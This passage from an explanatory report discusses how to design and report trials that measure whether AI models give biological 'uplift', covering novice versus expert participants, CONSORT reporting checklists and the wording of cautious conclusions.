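He thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials, especially on the operations side, is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Models now beat most benchmarks within months of release, so developers must keep paying for new ones.

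Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, and to consider in advance which results would trigger their use. Good filters take months to develop, so a company that waits for a positive result may have to delay a release or go ahead without them.

He leaves open whether trials overstate or understate real effects. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite an analysis arguing that assessments like Active Site's understate the risk, partly because people overrate the need for hands-on know-how. Repeating the same trial would not settle this. A better test would give some participants months of practice with AI beforehand, but it would take longer and cost more, and the models would change in the meantime.

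### Whether to study novices or experts

Some critics think trials of novices study the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so a new model should help them first. By the time novices succeed, experts may have had dangerous help for a long time. Past attackers also often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in its weapons programs, and a senior US government scientist probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

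The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would try to cause mass death, we would expect 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with biology doctorates. AI would then have to raise an expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as a novice's to add the same expected harm.

This is a good argument about total harm, but it doesn't address timing. A model might help experts a year before it helps novices, in which case a trial of experts would give an earlier warning. It also leaves out people between novices and experts. Suppose 3 million Americans have some university training in biology, which at the same rate would include three potential attackers. If AI raises the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points for novices, 5 for this middle group and 10 for experts, the expected numbers of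 extra attacks are 0.03, 0.15 and 0.02. These figures are invented, but they show that the middle group could matter most. Chan and colleagues also think people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Gupta and colleagues recruited close to this group for most domains, requiring at least one relevant college course but excluding people who had completed a major. They left out anyone more skilled because such people can already plan attacks, and including them would "conflate existing expert capability with AI-enabled uplift". That is a good reason to leave experts out of the test against fixed thresholds, which has no control arm, but not out of a randomized comparison, where their existing skill would appear in both arms and cancel out. Gupta and colleagues also argue that developers' safety frameworks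 mostly focus on whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. That describes the frameworks accurately, but the critics think this is the wrong question.

Righetti expects researchers running expert trials to have trouble recruiting teams of experts, defining success for research that nobody has done before, and supervising work that could be misused, so he wants them to start piloting designs now. One option is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, with half the experts using AI first. Comparing experts with themselves removes the large differences between them. But anything they learn from the AI in the first task may help them in the second, and it is hard to make two tasks equally difficult. Researchers should probably record time as well as success, since many experts would succeed without AI. Until such trials exist, Chan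 and colleagues' advice to report uplift separately for each level of expertise, and not to directly compare estimates from written tests, computer tasks and laboratories, is sound.

### What a report has to state

Readers can judge a proxy only if they know how the researchers measured it. In the words of the statistician Douglas Altman, "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". Medicine has had a reporting standard for randomized trials since 1996, called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version, a checklist of 30 items. It requires researchers to report the outcomes they specified in advance and any important changes they made after the trial began, with reasons. They must also describe how they delivered both the treatment and the comparison, which may differ from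 the plan.

For an uplift study, these details matter most:

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The target outcome, and why the proxy should track it | Otherwise readers have to guess what the study is evidence about |
| Model versions, tools, safeguards and any updates during the study | A result for a chatbot may not hold for an agent |
| Time allowed, and training in using AI | A null result after five hours is weaker than one after eight weeks |
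| Scoring rule and pass mark, and whether graders knew the arm | A lower pass mark changes what success means |
| What the control arm could use, and how many people broke the rules | The same model can look useful or useless depending on the comparison |
| Pilot results and the changes they led to | Readers can see whether the task was too hard or too easy |
| How many people in the AI arm used the AI, and how much | A tool that few people open can't reveal much about the effect of using it |

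CONSORT has extensions for special kinds of trial. A 2020 extension for medical AI covers details such as the version of the algorithm. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) adds a checklist for trials that measure a surrogate instead of the outcome patients care about. Uplift studies nearly always measure a surrogate too, so researchers reporting them should start with this checklist. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, excludes randomized trials of this kind. *Principles and Guidelines* offers 33 guidelines written for uplift trials, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

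Checklists probably make reports more complete. A review covering 16,604 medical trials found that reports in journals endorsing the CONSORT checklist were more complete on 25 of 27 items. Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove endorsement caused the difference, since careful journals may be more likely to endorse CONSORT.

Security concerns limit what biology and cybersecurity researchers can publish. Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest tiered access, in which vetted reviewers see the sensitive details and the public sees less. The time limit, scoring scale, control condition and number of participants seldom help an attacker, so security is rarely a good reason to leave them out.

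### Wording the conclusion

The template in *Principles and Guidelines* makes it easy to spot a claim that goes too far. The housing office might be tempted to announce that the assistant makes caseworkers 50 percent more accurate. Using the template, it would write:

"Among 80 new trainees who each decided one invented rent claim in 90 minutes, access to the assistant raised the share of correct decisions by an estimated 15 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −6 to 36), compared with a rulebook and browser. We have not tested experienced staff, incomplete claims or longer use."

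The office should also say how it checked the proxy, or that it did not check it, and give the direction of the errors it expects. In a safety study, "we found no uplift" should likewise become "we found no uplift on this route, for these users, with this model, and we can rule out an effect larger than this".

A single striking estimate is likely to shrink when others repeat the study. *Principles and Guidelines* reports that replications in the social and behavioral sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. Paskov and colleagues therefore recommend basing policy on several studies that use different methods. Such studies are most useful when they are likely to err in opposite directions. For example, a large effect is hard to dismiss if it appears both in a written test that probably exaggerates uplift and in a short laboratory trial that probably misses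 some of it.
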